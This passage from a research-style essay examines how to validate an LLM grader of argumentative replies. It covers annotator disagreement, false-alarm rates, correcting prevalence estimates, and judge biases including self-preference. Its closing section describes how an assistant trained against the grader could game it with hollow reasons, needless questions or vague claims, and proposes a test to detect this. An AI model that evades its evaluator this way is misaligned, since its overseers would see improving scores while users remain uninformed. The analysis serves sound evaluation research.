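It would be better to give a model a real exchange up to the user's challenge and ask for two replies of similar length and tone, one that gives a reason and one that avoids giving one without saying so. Annotators would label both without knowing the instructions, and the designer would keep only the pairs in which they found the intended difference. Because the same model writes both replies, the grader can't succeed by recognising that model's style. But a high score on these pairs only shows that the grader catches violations a model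 writes on request.

### Deciding in advance what counts as a good reply

*Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs* (Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak, September 2026) prepares its test another way, using 97 exchanges from US presidential debates in which one candidate attacks another's character. It allows three kinds of answer: a rebuttal gives evidence against the accusation, an undercutter denies that the accusation supports the conclusion, and a counterattack questions the attacker's own character. Five language models answered the same attacks, once as generic debaters and once as the candidate under attack.

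| Who answered | Rebuttal | Undercutter | Counterattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real candidates | 59% | 9% | 32% |
| Models as generic debaters (average) | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| Models in the candidate's role (average) | 76% | 7% | 17% |

Gajewska and colleagues consider the shortage of counterattacks a weakness and blame safety training, though they didn't compare models with and without it. Under the ten rules, the shortage might instead be a strength, because answering an attack with another attack can break Rule 1. Presidential debates are also a special activity type, so what politicians usually do in them is a poor guide to what an assistant should do.

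Setting the categories beforehand is still a good idea because it prevents researchers from adjusting the standard to fit the replies. For "Why the fastest?", the permitted replies would be a reason, a withdrawal, a necessary clarifying question, and a valid explanation of why the assistant owes no defence. The list also needs a "none of these" category. Gajewska and colleagues' scheme had no such category, so even a reply that ignored the attack had to count as one of its three permitted moves.

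In Gajewska and colleagues' test of five models, one person and two of the models, GPT 5.1 and Grok 4.1, classified the answers. The person's kappa with each model was just over 0.6, but some of the answers each model classified were its own. A test of the grader should use only answers from other models.

### How human disagreement limits the result

Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies contain a violation. A careful annotator marks 40 of those 50 but also marks 19 sound replies. A perfect grader flags exactly the 50 violations. When it is scored against the annotator's labels, its sensitivity appears to be only 68%, because it flagged 40 of the 59 replies the annotator marked. Its flags on the 10 violations the annotator missed count as false alarms.

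Errors in the labels can also make a grader seem more accurate than it is. If annotators tend to overlook violations in long, polite replies, a grader that overlooks the same ones will be marked correct. Collecting more labels in the same way won't fix this, because the annotators will keep making the same mistake.

*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports a study in which people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. Two people agreed on only 56% of cases (alpha of 0.118), while a model judge matched the majority vote 72% of the time. The higher figure doesn't show that the model understood persuasion better than people do, because a majority vote cancels out some individual quirks and is therefore easier to match than a single person's judgment. It is fairer to compare the model's 72% with the average share of annotators who were in the majority, which was about 65%.

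The designer should have several people label each reply, then compare the grader with each person and with the majority. If annotators still disagree about a reply after correcting their mistakes, the designer should keep it in a separate group rather than drop it, because dropping such replies would make the test easier than real use.

### Why most flags may be wrong

A grader with fairly high sensitivity and specificity can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 replies contain a violation. With a sensitivity of 0.80, the grader catches 40 of them. With a specificity of 0.90, it also flags 95 of the 950 sound replies. The table shows how these results change as specificity improves.

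| Specificity | Violations caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 0.98 | 40 | 19 | 68% |
| 0.995 | 40 | about 5 | 89% |

If the grader caught all 50 violations at a specificity of 0.90, the share of correct flags would rise only to 34%. As long as violations are rare, not flagging sound replies matters more than catching every violation.

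A small test can't measure specificity precisely enough to show what share of the grader's flags are right. If the grader passes 98 of 100 sound replies, the 95% confidence interval for its specificity runs from about 0.93 to 0.994. With 50 violations per 1,000 replies and a sensitivity of 0.80, between 38% and 88% of its flags could be right. If it passes 980 of 1,000 sound replies, the range narrows to between 58% and 76%.

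### Recovering the true rate

The grader with a specificity of 0.90 flags 135 of 1,000 replies, or 13.5%, although only 5% contain a violation. Someone who knows its error rates can work backwards from the flagged share:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected rate is (0.135 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.035 / 0.70 = 0.05. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to model judges.

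The correction gives a rate for the whole set but doesn't identify which flags are wrong. The corrected rate is also uncertain because the error rates are estimates. If the designer estimated them from 100 violations and 100 sound replies, Lee and colleagues' formula gives an interval from 0 to about 12.5% for the true share of violations. With 1,000 sound replies, the interval is about 1% to 9%. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a few replies of each kind first, then collecting more of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty, which will usually be sound replies when violations are rare.

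With very few labels, the correction can produce impossible rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one film catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The correction also fails if the grader flags nothing because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, no formula can recover the number of violations from a count of zero.

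The formula's denominator measures how well the grader separates violations from sound replies, and is 0 for a grader that flags at random. The smaller the denominator, the more the correction magnifies any error in the figures. Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that this magnification is especially risky when researchers use one set of error rates to compare two models.

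Suppose assistants X and Y both commit violations in 5% of their replies, but Y asks many clarifying questions, which the grader sometimes wrongly flags as violations. The grader's specificity is 0.98 for X and 0.90 for Y, and its sensitivity is 0.80 for both. If the designer uses X's error rates to correct both assistants' scores, the corrected violation rate is 5% for X and 14.7% for Y. Y then appears almost three times as bad as X because the grader misjudges its clarifying questions.

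Fiedler found a worse case in real data, where Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions. A model judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, though it did better with Qwen's.

Researchers who use the correction often have to assume that error rates measured on one sample hold for another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. The judge's sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968, measured on a sample that contained no pairs of human reviewers. The study applied these figures to pairs of human reviewers too, which it calls "a plausible but untested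 assumption".

Fiedler prefers a method that starts with the violation rate in a human-labelled sample of one assistant's replies. It adjusts that rate by comparing how often the grader flags the labelled replies with how often it flags the rest. The less the grader's verdicts resemble the human labels, the smaller the adjustment. In the biology case, this method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8, so it can't make a poor grader reliable either.

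### Biases of model judges

Validation should also check whether irrelevant features of a reply change the verdict. A single agreement figure won't reveal this, as Norman and colleagues' results show. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 85% of people's choices on MT-Bench, a widely used set of paired chat answers, but its kappa was only 0.51. Part of the gap probably comes from ties, which the 85% leaves out. Two other judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeated their own verdicts very consistently but often preferred an answer because of its position.

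Judges used to favour long answers, but the newer evidence is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges. Lukassen and colleagues found that five judges from 2026 rated padded answers lower, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo rated them higher. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges favoured longer answers, Claude favoured shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. These results don't necessarily conflict, since padding can affect a judge's verdict even if length hardly matters across ordinary answers. A designer can test whether padding affects the grader by adding three paragraphs about A's documentation to T3, which the grader should still mark as a violation.

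Lukassen and colleagues found that emotional language still sways judges from 2026. Many judges also stopped preferring a better answer when it contained an invented citation. Penalizing invented citations may make sense when choosing the better answer, but it would be a mistake in the burden test, where even an invented source counts as a reason.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 clinical questions and rank all eight answers to each. On average, each model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models placed it. All eight favored their own answers, even though the researchers had hidden which model wrote each answer. The preference appeared both with and without written criteria.

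Models can favor their own output even when the criteria are yes-or-no questions that a computer can check. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models whether programs passed particular tests. When a program failed, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to say that it had passed if GPT-5 had written it. GPT-5 was right about 97% of the tests, so this ratio compares small error rates. Four of the twelve judges showed no clear preference for their own programs. On a different benchmark, a majority vote among five model families reduced the preference but didn't eliminate it. A designer should therefore avoid grading an assistant with the same model or a close relative, and should report error rates for each assistant separately.

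*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the criterion for judging medical chat replies and left everything else unchanged. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of cases for one model's replies and 32.2% for another's. A small model, Mistral-7B, had written the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty despite a manual check. Still, the result suggests a simple test of whether the grader gives opposite answers, as it should, to "Does the reply give a reason for the claim?" and "Does the reply fail to give a reason for the claim?"

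A grader's verdict sometimes changes when its prompt is reworded, even if the meaning stays the same. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two equivalent prompts on ten questions and found that the majority verdict changed for several. *JudgeSense* (2026), an 880-item benchmark for this problem, notes that a judge can agree well with people on average and still change its verdict on individual items. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini became less sensitive to wording when the researchers turned the criteria into a fixed specification and adjusted the scores afterwards. The designer should settle the wording before using the held-out set, because the measured accuracy applies only to that model with that prompt.

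### Judging replies in pairs

A grader could compare two replies and choose the better one instead of labelling each reply separately. People often find this easier than assigning a score. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) had 12 models compare arguments on logic, persuasiveness, and how far they helped resolve a disagreement. The best model, Llama-70B, reached a kappa of 0.493 with crowdworkers. Only one crowdworker judged each pair, so we don't know how well two people would have agreed or how close the model came to that limit.

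Choosing between pairs of replies isn't always more accurate than rating each one. Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, asked models to rate replies to hateful posts, and separately to choose the better of two replies. On coherence, Qwen 2.5 72B's kappa with experts was 0.25 when it chose directly and 0.35 when the researchers derived its choices from its ratings. For Mixtral 8×7B, the kappas were 0.07 and 0.34. The comparison may favour ratings, because the researchers also derived the experts' choices from ratings. Two of the models had a kappa of 0.76 with each other but at most 0.21 with the experts, so agreement between two graders is poor evidence that they are right.

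Pairwise judging also increased own-model preference in Pombal and colleagues' experiments. It is poorly suited to detecting violations, because the better of two replies may still shift the burden of proof, and the worse one may be sound but dull. It would be more useful for checking whether the grader can tell which version of a minimal pair contains the fault.

### What the scores can be used for

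How accurate the grader has to be depends on what someone wants to do with its verdicts.

| Use | What it requires | Is 0.80 sensitivity and 0.90 specificity enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing assistants | Error rates measured separately for each assistant | Possibly, with many human labels |
| Selecting replies for human review | High sensitivity and a manageable number of false alarms | Often |
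| Judging a single reply | Very few false alarms, and quotations that a person can check | No |
| Training an assistant | Verdicts that stay accurate as the assistant adapts to them | No |

When comparing assistants, the grader's mistakes on individual replies matter less than whether it makes them equally often for each assistant. The difference in violation rates also has to be larger than the uncertainty, so most claims that one assistant's rate is one percentage point lower than another's are unsupported.

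With a grader that had these figures, human reviewers would read 135 replies instead of 1,000 and still find 40 of the 50 violations. The other 10 would be among the 865 replies it passed. Checking 100 of those at random would turn up about one, too few to estimate how many the grader missed. If the grader gives a probability, reviewers can also read the replies it was unsure about. Lukassen and colleagues tested models that return a probability for each option instead of writing text. In most of their tests, irrelevant changes reversed 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. Emotional tone and invented citations reversed even confident verdicts, so a high probability doesn't guarantee that a verdict is correct.

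Using the grader to judge a single reply is harder to justify. If a chat service warned users whenever the grader found a violation, seven out of ten warnings would be false. If 5% of replies contain violations, the grader would need a specificity of about 0.995 for nine out of ten warnings to be right. Even then, users should see the words that led to the verdict.

### Training against the grader

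A developer might reward an assistant during training whenever the grader passes its reply. This would reinforce giving reasons, but it would also reinforce any evasions that the grader misses.

Under the burden-of-proof prompt, an assistant could reduce its reported violations in several ways without leaving the user better informed. The prompt allows weak reasons, so the assistant could answer "Why the fastest?" with "Because its overall performance leads the field", which mostly repeats the claim. The prompt also allows questions that help the assistant defend its claim, so the assistant could ask for details it doesn't need. Or it could avoid clear claims altogether, leaving the user nothing to challenge.

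Pragma-dialecticians explain disguised violations by the arguer's wish to seem reasonable. Training against a grader could produce them without that wish, because it rewards evasions that look sound. Over time, the assistant's violations would look more like legitimate moves, and the grader's originally measured sensitivity would no longer apply.

Lukassen and colleagues found some indirect evidence that the scores are open to this. In four of their tests, an irrelevant change moved the typical model's probability by more than 0.10 on about a fifth of the prompts without reversing the verdict. They point out that these shifts matter when the probability serves as a reward, since an assistant could gain from a change in tone or a citation even if no verdict changed. They didn't train an assistant on these scores, so their results don't show that an assistant would learn to do this.

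A direct test would be to train an assistant against the grader and have annotators label replies from before and after training, without knowing which were which. If the share of replies the grader flagged fell from 13.5% to 8% but the annotators still found violations in 5%, the assistant would have learned to satisfy the grader without getting better at defending its claims. The developer would need new human labels to notice this, because the grader's scores alone would show an improvement.
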